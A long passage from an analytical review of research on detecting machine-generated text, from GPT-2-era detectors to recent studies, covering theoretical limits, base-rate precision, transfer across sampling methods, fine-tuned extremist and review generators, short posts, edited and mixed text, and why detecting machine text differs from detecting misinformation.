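Five flags is a good compromise here. Solaiman and colleagues report that the Middlebury Institute's researchers likewise concluded from their fine-tuning tests that it is reasonable to suspect an account if a detector with almost no false positives flags even 1 or 2 percent of the account's output.

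Flagging 2 percent of machine posts and 0.1 percent of human posts gives a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.019. Reaching an AUROC of 0.90 at that distance takes about 8,300 texts under the general formula of Chakraborty and colleagues. The example needs far fewer because human posts are flagged so rarely that a flag is 20 times as likely on a machine post as on a human one. The general formula also has to cover cases where the revealing feature is common in human writing.

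The rule's precision still depends on the base rate. Among a million human accounts and 1,000 machine accounts, the five-flag rule labels about 1,140 accounts as machines, 85 percent of them correctly. With only 100 machine accounts, precision falls to about 36 percent. The rule also catches only about 60 percent of accounts where a person writes half of the 500 posts and a machine writes the rest.

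The threshold has to rise with the number of posts, since a person who writes 5,000 posts will get five false flags on average. Chen and Wang (2024) address this problem in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. Their program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, with each new post, bets that the account's detector scores differ from those of known human texts. On a human account the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. A platform can check the account after every post and stop when the stake reaches 20, without raising the false positive rate above 5 percent.

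### Differences among human writers

Chen and Wang's guarantee covers only people whose average detector score matches that of the human texts used for comparison. The five-flag example similarly assumes that every person has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If one writer in 1,000 instead has a rate of 1 percent, the average across all writers barely changes, but each of these writers has a 56 percent chance of collecting five flags in 500 posts. The number of people wrongly flagged then rises from about 170 to 730 per million.

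Rates do differ between groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that, in a test on Reddit posts of exactly 300 words, a detector flagged 1.7 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.2 percent of posts by Reddit users in general. If people wrote all of these posts, even the lower rate is far too high for the example above, because most ordinary users would collect five flags within 500 posts.

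In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) includes such differences in the mathematics. Both 2023 results assume that human writing comes from a single, known source, but a university marking one essay does not know how that student normally writes. Suppose 10 percent of students write within a TV of 0.05 of a model's output. A detector that catches 80 percent of machine essays must then flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5 percent, of human essays. If the university requires a false positive rate below 1 percent for every student, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of machine essays.

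Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and admits that nobody has measured the real ones. The logic holds however good the language model is. A platform therefore learns most from an account's posts by comparing them with the same person's earlier writing, which a new account doesn't have.

### How close real models are to the limit

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least the share of machine texts a detector catches minus its false positive rate. OpenAI's best GPT-2 detector correctly classified about 95 percent of texts in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, which implies a TV of at least about 0.90 for the roughly 500-token texts in that test.

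Newer models have not obviously come closer to human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents averaging 751 words. The best detector caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01 percent of English human texts. TV must therefore be about 0.97 or higher for this collection. Garland's formula also implies that very few of the human writers in the collection closely resemble the models. The two tests used different texts, so they don't measure a trend, but they give no sign that TV is approaching zero.

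This is a problem for the argument in *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), which repeats the mathematical limit and describes convergence on human writing as the intended goal of training. That description fits GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token. Companies train current chat models further to give useful answers, which doesn't require them to write as people do. Chakraborty and colleagues make the related point that a model built to help people write better may write differently from them for that reason.

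A low score, by contrast, doesn't prove that TV is small, because the detector may be poor. Measuring TV requires access to both sources. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* how to estimate the distance between two language models by querying them repeatedly. This method can't be applied to human writing, because nobody can query a human population for the probability of its next word.

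A detector with access only to the generator can run a more limited test. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that long texts from a language model almost always belong to a tiny "typical set", in which the text is about as surprising to the model as the model's own probabilities predict. A long text outside the set almost certainly came from elsewhere. But the theorem does not show how often human texts fall inside the set, and checking a text requires the model's probabilities, which a platform lacks when a propagandist has fine-tuned a private copy. None of these results measures total variation distance (TV) for short political posts from such a model.

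## Laboratory tests on text taken straight from GPT-2

Within months of GPT-2's announcement, several research groups tested how well detectors could recognise its output. The conditions favoured the detectors because the researchers usually knew which model had written the text, could produce thousands of labelled examples, and did nothing to disguise them. The scores are therefore close to the best that 2019 detectors could achieve.

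### OpenAI's detectors

OpenAI published its GPT-2 samples with 250,000 human-written web documents from the collection it had used to build the model. The tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The simplest detector counted words and pairs of words. Clark, Radford and Wu, three OpenAI researchers, published its accuracy on each model.

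| GPT-2 model | Untruncated sampling | Top-k sampling (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 88% | 97% |
| 355 million | 89% | 95% |
| 774 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Text from the larger models was generally harder to detect, and top-k text was easier to detect at every size. Clark and colleagues found that truncated sampling produced too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, a difference visible in word counts. Accuracy was roughly 15 percent lower on passages of 500 characters, which is about one long paragraph and longer than many social media posts.

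Zero-shot detection did worse than counting words. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest GPT-2 model, using a threshold on total probability, detected top-k text with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. This method flags unusually probable text, so it misses untruncated output, which is less probable than human writing. Using a larger scoring model didn't reliably help. On top-k text, the smallest GPT-2 detected the largest model's output as well as the largest model did, but the largest detected the smallest model's output poorly.

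OpenAI's best detector, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, was about 95 percent accurate on 510-token texts from the largest GPT-2. Accuracy passed 90 percent at around 100 tokens, or 70 English words, and training on passages of varying length improved it considerably on short texts. OpenAI still considered 95 percent too low for a detector working alone, and recommended combining detection with metadata, human judgment and public education.

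### Colouring words by predictability

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) described a tool that helps a person judge whether a machine wrote a text. The tool runs a language model, such as the smallest GPT-2, over the finished text. At each position, the model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability, given the preceding words. The tool then colours the word that actually appears green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. After "The mayor opened the new", the word "bridge" would probably be green and "velodrome" red or purple.

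Machine text is mostly green and yellow, the colours for likely words, because the usual sampling methods favour those words. In one sample from the largest GPT-2, no word was purple and very few were red. In the texts Gehrmann and colleagues compared, human writers used words outside the 100 most likely about 2.4 times as often as the machines did.

Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing took part in a test of the tool. Each student judged five texts without the tool's colours, received a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, under a 90-second limit. Each set contained two passages from the New York Times, two from GPT-2, and one from Heliograf, the Washington Post's program for writing routine sports and election reports. Accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent.

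Some of that gain may have come from practice, since every student used the colours in the second round. The GPT-2 passages also suited the tool, because a temperature of 0.7 made the model choose likely words more often. Gehrmann and colleagues recognised that an adversary could defeat the colours by making the model choose unlikely words, but they expected this to make the text less coherent and so easier for readers to doubt.

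### Grover as adversary and verifier

Zellers and colleagues used Grover to write the adversary's fake stories in their game between an adversary and a verifier. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news, in three sizes matching the 124-million, 355-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2. A Grover user can specify an outlet, a date and a headline instead of writing an opening, as with GPT-2, and the model writes the article. It can then invent an author and improve the headline.

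Crowd workers first rated 100 articles of each kind, with three workers per article, to test whether the articles would convince readers. Propaganda from real websites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's versions scored 2.42. For mainstream journalism, however, readers preferred the human articles.

Raters were asked whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the rating measures style more than belief. Grover also wrote a new article from the headline and other details rather than editing the original propaganda, and some of the message was lost. The match between article and headline fell from 2.85 to 2.64 out of 3. A propagandist who needs a precise message might not accept that loss.

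The researchers trained several detectors for the verifier role on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones, then tested them on 8,000 other articles. The table gives each detector's accuracy against the largest Grover model, at the sampling setting that was hardest for that detector.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 92% |
| Grover | 355 million | 80% |
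| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70% |
| BERT, a text-analysis model similar to RoBERTa | 340 million | 68% |
| FastText, which uses word counts | 11 million | 64% |

Zellers and colleagues summarise the result as 92 percent for Grover against 73 percent for the best other detector, but their detailed results for this test show no rival above about 70 percent. Much of the gap comes from size, since the winning Grover had over four times as many parameters as any rival. Among the mid-sized detectors, Grover's lead over GPT-2 shrinks to about nine points.

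"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes Grover's remaining advantage to traces that generated text carries with or without truncation. With untruncated sampling, an occasional odd word leads the model into contexts unlike its training text, and the writing drifts further from human language as it gets longer. Truncation prevents this drift but leaves a different trace, because the model never picks from the tail of least likely words. If the tail holds 4 percent of the probability and a person's word choices follow the same probabilities, that person would write 200 tokens without using the tail only about once in 3,500 attempts. Detection was hardest with nucleus sampling at a p of roughly 0.94 to 0.98, where neither trace is strong.

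To spot the missing tail of unlikely words, a detector has to estimate where the generator's tail begins, and another copy of the generator does this best. The Grover detector was nearly a copy because it started from a version saved late in the generator's training.

### The argument for releasing generators

In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers argued that keeping generators private would hurt defenders more than attackers. Training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could build a similar or larger model, while researchers without access to Grover would lose their best detector. Zellers also thought the immediate danger was limited because directing Grover still took a lot of human work. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups.

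An experiment with few examples from the adversary's model supports this argument better than the 92 percent figure does. When Zellers and colleagues gave the detector between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover and no other machine text, its accuracy stayed around 50 percent. Adding thousands of articles from the mid-sized Grover raised it to about 78 percent. Text from a weaker, public version of the adversary's model therefore made up for much of the shortage.

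Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing models helps the defence, but objected that it also enables misuse and that the defences can fail. In their tests, RoBERTa, which has a different architecture from GPT-2, consistently detected GPT-2's output better than GPT-2 models of equal capacity did. This contradicted the idea that the best generator is the best detector. They suggested that RoBERTa benefits from using the words on both sides of each position, whereas GPT-2 uses only the preceding ones.

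Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, noted the contradiction and pointed out that the Grover team never tested whether BERT was best at detecting BERT's own text. The number of training examples may explain part of the disagreement. On product reviews, Jawahar and colleagues found that RoBERTa needed 15,000 examples of each class to reach 90 percent accuracy on top-k text, 50,000 on nucleus text and 200,000 on untruncated text. The Grover tests used only 5,000. A detector's familiarity with the generator probably matters most when training examples are scarce.

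In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested 23 models as zero-shot detectors of text from 15 generators, including GPT-2. Their method changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls, which tends to be further for a model's own output than for human writing. Models were usually best at recognising their own text, but a small model with 125 million parameters came within 0.07 AUROC of that performance on average. Larger models were worse at recognising text from other models. A defender without the generator therefore loses some accuracy but can still detect much of its output.

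### Fooling people and fooling machines

The sampling method affects readers and detectors differently. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with three sampling methods. They fine-tuned a separate BERT detector for each method and asked people to judge some of the same kinds of text. The table gives the accuracy on 192-token excerpts.

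| Sampling method | Trained readers | BERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

People had the most trouble identifying top-k text, which the detector caught most easily. Removing unlikely words prevents many of the strange phrases that readers notice, but the text then uses common words too often, which a program can measure. Readers were better at noticing changes of topic and false statements, such as a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital".

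The trade-off is less clear for the other two methods. Nucleus sampling removes some unlikely words, yet readers caught its text more often than untruncated text. With fewer than 90 judgments of machine text per method, that difference could be due to chance.

The readers in the table were 22 university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group. They were 71.4 percent accurate overall, and the best of them exceeded 85 percent. Crowd workers without this preparation scored about 50 percent. Two students judging the same excerpt agreed only 59 percent of the time.

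Ippolito and colleagues also found that some generated texts were easy to detect because of how they began. Without a prompt, top-k sampling always picks the first token from the same 40 candidates, and a detector could classify two-token texts with about 90 percent accuracy. Starting each text with one human-written word cut accuracy to about 65 percent. The difference shrank to six percentage points at 192 tokens, but tests on short unprompted samples still overstate how well detectors would work on replies to real posts.

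A propagandist using GPT-2 therefore faced a tradeoff, because the settings that produced text that read best to people also left the clearest statistical trace. The tradeoff comes from GPT-2's tendency to pick unlikely words that don't make sense, so a model that did this less often would have less need to remove unlikely words.

### Changing the generator after training the detector

The detectors above were trained and tested on text from the same sampling method. Ippolito and colleagues then tested each detector on text from the other methods. Scores on the matching method differ slightly from those in their first comparison.

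| Detector trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Untruncated | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The accuracy of a detector trained on top-k text from GPT-2 fell from 90.1 to 43.8 percent, worse than guessing, on text that GPT-2 generated with untruncated sampling. The detector had learned to associate common words with machine-written text, and untruncated text contains many rare words. It classified nearly every text in the test set as human, giving an average probability of only 14.5 percent that a text was machine-written, though about half were.

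OpenAI's stronger detector had the same weakness. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 and got 99 percent accuracy on other top-k text, but 73 percent on nucleus text and 50 percent on untruncated text. When they trained it on nucleus text instead, accuracy stayed between 94 and 97 percent across all three sampling methods and all four model sizes. Nucleus text shares some features with each of the other two kinds, which probably explains why it works so well as training material.

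The choice of sampling method matters to the claim that detectors adapt too slowly, because a propagandist can switch methods with almost no effort, and the switch could completely defeat a carelessly trained detector. But a defender who has the model can train the detector in advance on text generated with every common method, which removes most of the propagandist's advantage.

Detectors trained on a large GPT-2 worked well on smaller ones, but RoBERTa trained on untruncated text from the smallest model scored 99 percent on that model and 85 percent on the largest. This favours an attacker with a larger model than any the defender can use. More encouragingly, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that detectors trained on a medium-sized model could also detect text from its larger version, though no detector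 worked on every generator.

Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, went further and changed the generator's training data. Their detector's accuracy on the largest GPT-2 depended on the text it had trained on:

| Source of the detector's machine-written training text | Top-k | Untruncated |
|---|---|---|
| The largest GPT-2 | 95% | 99% |
| The smallest GPT-2 | 90% | 92% |
| Other models, trained on news, books and Wikipedia | 79% | 61% |

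The bottom row is closest to the situation of a platform facing an unknown generator. Part of the drop again comes from sampling, because the other models had used top-k with a k of 10. Subject matter also had a large effect. In a harder test, where a machine had written only 20 or 40 tokens at the start or end of a passage, a detector trained on books scored 92 percent on books but 59 percent on Wikipedia. Training on news, books and Wikipedia together raised the Wikipedia score to 81 percent.

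Bakhtin and colleagues also found that their detector rated blocks of random text as more human than real writing. They concluded that it had learned the patterns of the generator used to train it, not those of human language. A detector like this labels anything unfamiliar as human, including text from a new kind of generator.

### What balanced tests hide

Most of these studies report accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts. Machine text is usually much rarer on a real platform, which lowers precision, as the earlier cost calculations showed. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. A detector that correctly labels 99 percent of human texts and 91 percent of machine texts has an accuracy of 95 percent in these tests. A detector with those figures reversed has the same accuracy but wrongly flags nine times as many human texts.

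More recent studies often fix the false positive rate and report the share of machine texts caught. In a balanced test described in *MGTEVAL* (2026), a RoBERTa detector was 93.5 percent accurate. With its threshold set to flag at most 1 percent of human texts, it caught 87 percent of machine texts.

Thresholds chosen in one setting may also fail in another. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives false positive rates for the GPT-2-era detectors on a later benchmark, at a default threshold of 0.5. The smaller RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of human texts and the larger one 2.9 percent. An automatic version of GLTR flagged 99.3 percent, which makes it useless at that setting. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the larger RoBERTa detector's rate to 0.25 percent but made it miss more machine text.

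The choice of human writing can change the result just as much. Gehrmann and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a detector using GLTR's word ranks, with human text from newspapers, children's books and scientific abstracts. Ippolito and colleagues got only 0.52 to 0.56 from a similar detector when the human text came from the same kinds of web pages as GPT-2's training data. They attribute the gap to the human texts, since a detector can score well just by distinguishing children's books from web pages. The comparison isn't exact, because the two detectors grouped the ranks differently. Ippolito and colleagues' score is also strangely low for top-k text, since a model limited to its 40 likeliest words never produces one from outside its top 100.

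The same problem affects current detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open detector at a threshold that produced 1 percent false positives on benchmark texts. The rate was 4.5 percent on English-only web pages, though this may be somewhat too high because some pages assumed to be human-written could contain machine text. The errors were concentrated on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

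The 2019 scores are mainly of historical interest because they describe a far weaker generator than a propagandist can now use for almost nothing. They also describe adversaries who did not modify the model, although Clark and colleagues had already seen their word-count detector fall from 93 to 70 percent after the model was fine-tuned. About half of that drop was due to shorter texts. The transfer results remain more relevant than the accuracy figures. *DetectGPT* (2023) still described trained detectors as overfitting to the model, sampling method and topic of their training examples.

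## Tests on fine-tuned, short, mixed and edited text

A propagandist would probably change GPT-2 or its output before posting. They could fine-tune the model on texts that match their politics, keep the posts short, add machine-written sentences to human articles, or edit the drafts. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested detectors against changes like these.

### GPT-2 trained on extremist writing

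Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute published their first results in 2019, as an appendix to the report by Solaiman and colleagues. They expected extremists to care more about commentary than about fake news. A group that wants to swamp the discussion under a popular video needs many replies that roughly fit the topic and express the group's ideology.

The Middlebury researchers collected manifestos, speeches and other texts from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. Each copy then generated about 50 long passages from the same opening words and several dozen more without a prompt.

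The researchers had no reliable scale for measuring ideology, so they measured vocabulary instead. Each fine-tuned model's distinctive terms matched its ideology, while those of ordinary GPT-2 covered a wide mix of subjects. Programs that sort texts by topic also separated the passages largely by ideology, although in one analysis the white supremacist topic was hard to recognise.

A generated passage can use an ideology's vocabulary while contradicting its position. One passage from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the model's usual position. The researchers suspected that the model had copied part of a manifesto that presents opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. A propagandist would need a human reviewer to catch such errors. The text can still be convincing, however. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, a later survey experiment,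 found that synthetic extremist writing confused leading experts.

The researchers then gave the passages to the public version of the largest Grover detector, which had not been trained on examples from the fine-tuned models. It labelled only a small percentage of those models' output as machine-written, a far worse result than on ordinary GPT-2 text. The researchers concluded that detecting fake extremist text in real time remained unrealistic.

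They still saw a use for the detector because it labelled nearly all the human texts correctly. They therefore held that suspicion of a network was justified if the detector flagged even 1 or 2 percent of its posts. This rule works only if the false positive rate is far below 1 percent.

The Middlebury test was too small to establish such a low false positive rate, and other evidence suggests that Grover's rate was much higher on some kinds of text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran the same public detector on ordinary GPT-2 output and human web pages. It caught 98 percent of the machine texts, but only 84 percent of the texts it flagged were machine-written. With equal numbers of each kind, it wrongly flagged about 19 percent of the human pages. Grover may have labeled both the human extremist texts and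 GPT-2's imitations as human because neither resembled the machine-written news in its training data. Before using the rule on a network, an investigator would have to measure its false positive rate on human posts of the same kind.

### Fake product reviews

OpenAI tested fine-tuning on a less charged subject, Amazon reviews. When Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reviews but used the original model for detection, accuracy dropped to 76 percent. The fairest comparison is probably the 83 to 85 percent that their zero-shot detector reached on ordinary top-k text. Their RoBERTa detector did better on fine-tuned output when it was trained on examples from several sampling methods.

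*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an attacker with little expertise could flood a website with fake reviews. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.6 million Amazon reviews and another on 560,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses. Training on data-centre graphics hardware took two weeks for Amazon and five days for Yelp. Each model then wrote new reviews based on real ones.

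About two-thirds of the generated reviews kept the positive or negative tone of the original. A second program, which judged tone with 96 percent accuracy, discarded the rest. This reduces the work of human review, since nobody has to read the drafts to check their tone. It wouldn't catch every problem, because some reviews kept the tone but changed the subject.

Eighty volunteers tried to pick the real review from a set of four. They succeeded 26 percent of the time with Amazon reviews and 28 percent with Yelp reviews, while random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

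In the first version of the study, Grover caught 97 percent of the fake Amazon reviews and 87 percent of the fake Yelp ones. This test of Grover included only fakes, so a detector that called every review machine-written would have scored 100 percent. Solaiman and colleagues repeated the 97 percent figure in their own report.

In December 2019, Adelani and colleagues published a revised version that counted both missed machine texts and wrongly flagged human ones. It gave each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector makes both errors at the same rate. Guessing gives 50 percent, and lower is better.

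| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Grover | 40.7% |
| GLTR's word ranks | 38.5% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 23.5% |
| Best combination of detectors | 22.5% |

If 100 of 1,000 reviews were fake, OpenAI's detector would catch about 76 of them at this threshold and wrongly flag about 212 real reviews, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Combining the detectors barely helped, which suggests that they mostly failed on the same reviews.

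### Short posts

The fake reviews averaged 94 words, longer than most posts on Twitter. In *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) tested 13 detectors on 25,572 tweets actually posted there, half from 23 bots and half from the 17 people the bots imitated. Detectors based on word counts were about 80 percent accurate, and the best fine-tuned language model was about 90 percent accurate.

The overall scores overstate how well the detectors recognised GPT-2's tweets, because GPT-2 wrote less than a third of the bot tweets. Older, simpler programs wrote most of the others, and nearly all the detectors recognised those easily. All 13 had trouble with GPT-2's tweets, and Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, report about 70 percent accuracy on them. A detector that read the tweets one character at a time did best on GPT-2's,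 ahead of the larger models that led the overall ranking.

Real propaganda accounts could be easier or harder to detect than these bots. Fagni and colleagues found the bots through profiles and public code that mentioned automatic text generation, so the bots weren't hiding. A single bot also wrote nearly half of the GPT-2 tweets, so its habits strongly influenced the result.

Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection*, measured the effect of length separately. They trained and tested a RoBERTa detector on text from the largest GPT-2, using the same length and sampling method in training and testing.

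| Length in tokens | Untruncated | Nucleus (p = 0.96) | Top-k (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 128 | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| 64 | 88% | 86% | 97% |
| 32 | 77% | 76% | not reported |

They estimated that a tweet is at most roughly 64 tokens long. Even with full knowledge of the generator, the detector was wrong about one time in seven on nucleus text of that length, and nearly one time in four on text half as long. Top-k text was still easy to detect at 64 tokens. Judging an account's posts together recovers some of the lost accuracy, but not for a new account with only a few posts.

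### Generators the detector has not seen

Pagnoni and colleagues also considered defenders who don't know exactly which generator a propagandist uses. For each situation, they looked for the detector with the best worst-case result. The table gives those worst-case results and the team's estimates of the propagandist's costs.

| Propagandist's generator | Worst accuracy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
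| A model the defender also has | 92.8% | up to about $130,000 |
| A known model, fine-tuned on a new subject | 74.2% | $100,000 or more |
| A model the defender has never seen | 64.8% | $100,000 to over $1 million |

The first figure, 92.8 percent, is too favourable to the defender because the detector was both trained and tested on GPT-3 text generated with nucleus sampling. In a separate test across several generators, detectors trained on nucleus-sampled text lost an average of 8.6 percentage points when the generator switched to untruncated sampling. A similar loss would lower the 92.8 percent to about 84. Nucleus-sampled text was still the best training material, as in OpenAI's tests.

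For the second situation, the researchers fine-tuned several generators on news about COVID-19. A RoBERTa detector trained on the fine-tuned output of the largest GPT-2 was 95 percent accurate. One trained on the same model's ordinary output scored 70 percent on the COVID-19 text, and a detector built on ELECTRA scored 79 percent. ELECTRA, a text-analysis model, learned by spotting words that another language model had replaced. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest this task prepared it to detect unfamiliar machine text.

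These drops probably had other causes besides fine-tuning. The human texts in the test also changed, from general web pages to COVID-19 news, and a detector can misclassify human writing on a subject it wasn't trained on. The worst score, 74.2 percent, was on text from GPT-Neo, an open model larger than GPT-2, so both the generator and the subject were new to the detector.

Musser's later figure of $600 and the modest equipment that Adelani and colleagues used suggest that a propagandist on a small budget could reach the second row of the table, although the table's cost estimates imply that fine-tuning requires a well-funded group. The third row may not require much money either, because any newly released open model is unfamiliar to a detector until someone retrains it. The defender can download the same model, so the propagandist's advantage should be temporary. Pagnoni and colleagues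 recommended that developers release a strong detector with each new generator, along with samples of the generator's training data and output.

### When retraining fails

In the COVID-19 test, examples from the fine-tuned generator restored almost all of the detector's accuracy. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found a case where such examples didn't help. They used the smallest GPT-2 as the generator and a BERT model of similar size as the detector, and compared GPT-2's output with 10,000 human-written descriptions of images.

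Before fine-tuning, the detector was about 90 percent accurate. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same human descriptions, the detector could no longer distinguish GPT-2's output from the human text, even though it had trained on correctly labelled examples of that output. The mathematical limits predict this result when a model's writing is very close to the human writing it is compared with.

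The conditions suited the attacker. Image descriptions are short and follow a narrow pattern, which leaves few differences to find. Both models were small, and the attacker had the same texts that the defender used as examples of human writing. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 30 percent of a collection that combined the descriptions with news, the detector still reached 88 percent. They then trained GPT-2 further to avoid detection, which worked, but the quality of its writing collapsed.

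Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues argue that their results are strong evidence against using fine-tuned language models as detectors at all. Their argument goes too far for news articles, where Pagnoni and colleagues got good results by retraining. It is more convincing for short posts in a uniform style, such as slogans or one-line replies. Attackers can collect public posts from the community they want to imitate, even if they don't know which human texts a company used to train its detector.

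### Identifying which model wrote a text

An investigator who knows that some posts are machine-generated may also want to know which model wrote them, since a shared private model could link accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, studied this problem on a Reddit forum whose 108 participants were all bots replying to one another. Each bot was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on half a million posts and comments from a different Reddit community.

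The researchers' best program, which read at most 75 tokens of each comment, named the right bot a little under half the time. Guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The right bot was among the program's top ten candidates for about 70 percent of comments. When the program could decline to answer, about 87 percent of its answers were correct, but it named the right bot for only 27 percent of all comments.

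These scores measure how well the program told bots apart, not whether it could tell a bot from a person. The program also grouped comments by the subject of the community each bot had trained on, so it would probably do worse with two propagandists who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on posts about the same election. The program also needs sample text from each candidate model, which a platform may not have.

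Diwan and colleagues also reported a result that is more useful for ordinary detection. The bots picked up the vocabulary of their communities, but the bots' vocabularies overlapped more with one another than the human communities' did. Fine-tuning had left some of the original GPT-2's patterns in place, and a detector might learn to recognise them.

### Edits and accidental clues

Pagnoni et al. and Fagni et al. both cite early experiments in which small changes to the letters or spelling of a finished text made GPT-era detectors much less reliable. A reader would hardly notice some of these changes, but they alter the statistics that the detector measures.

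Part of the reason is that detectors often rely on accidental features of their training data. In one collection that Pagnoni and colleagues used, only the human articles had extra spaces before punctuation. A detector trained on it was 99.9 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 60 percent on text without this difference. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues built a detector that was almost perfect when the machine texts were longer or shorter than the human ones, but it lost much of that success once they made the lengths equal.

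A platform can counter the simplest edits by standardising spaces and characters before it scores a post. Combining several detectors also helps a little. Pagnoni and colleagues combined three, each trained on text from a different sampling method, and raised accuracy on a mixture of GPT-2 text from 94.4 to 96.0 percent. Neither measure helps much when a person rewrites the sentences, because the text is then partly human writing.

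### Machine sentences in human articles

Schuster and colleagues tested detection of mixed text by having the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 continue the first 500 words of New York Times articles. GPT-2 wrote 20 percent of the text in one version and 1 percent, or a single sentence, in another. The table gives the accuracy of the largest Grover detector before and after it trained on examples from the same attacker.

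| Machine-written text | Before training on examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole articles by the largest GPT-2 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 percent of a human article | 51% | 95% |
| One sentence in a human article | 37% | 95% |

When the detector had learned only from articles that were entirely human or entirely machine-written, it did no better than guessing on mixed articles and caught only about 1 percent of those with a single machine-written sentence. After it was given examples of mixed articles, it could find one generated sentence in a long human article. This counts against the idea that a propagandist can hide generated text simply by surrounding it with human writing.

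The machine-written part always came at the end, which made the detector's task easier because it could learn where to look. In a harder version, Grover wrote the added sentence as an answer to a question about the article, and accuracy fell to 83 percent. The change of generator may have caused some of that drop, because this Grover model was stronger than the GPT-2 that wrote the other continuations.

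### True and false text from the same model

In their main experiment, Schuster and colleagues tested whether a detector that relies on style could recognise misinformation when honest writers also use language models. They started with CNN news articles and questions about them, and had Grover add an answer to each article. Human annotators removed the 29 percent of answers that were nonsensical and sorted the rest into true and false. This imitates two people using the same writing tool, one keeping only its true suggestions and the other only its false ones.

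After training on examples of true and false answers, the detector told them apart with 71 percent accuracy. Some of this accuracy came from differences in length. An answer counted as false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that used only length scored 56 percent. On answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy was 62 percent.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the meaning of New York Times articles by adding and removing negations. They used GPT-2 to help choose places where a "not" would sound natural. With two changes in an article, the detector was 53 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. With ten, it was only 65 percent accurate. People had written nearly every word of these articles, so there was almost no machine style to detect.

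People tend to write differently when they deceive, so style can help expose human liars. Earlier studies found that some words and grammatical patterns were more common in deceptive reviews and false statements. With a language model, the user's reason for wanting the text does not affect the choice of words unless it changes the prompt. In the CNN experiment, the same model wrote the true and false answers in the same way, and people sorted them only afterwards.

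A detector that perfectly identifies machine-written text could therefore still be poor at identifying misinformation. If a newspaper and a propaganda site use the same model to finish their articles, a detector that catches 95 percent of machine text will flag 95 percent of the articles from each. Schuster and colleagues add that machine-written lies may be harder to detect than those written by people, because the machine removes the clues that a human liar would leave.

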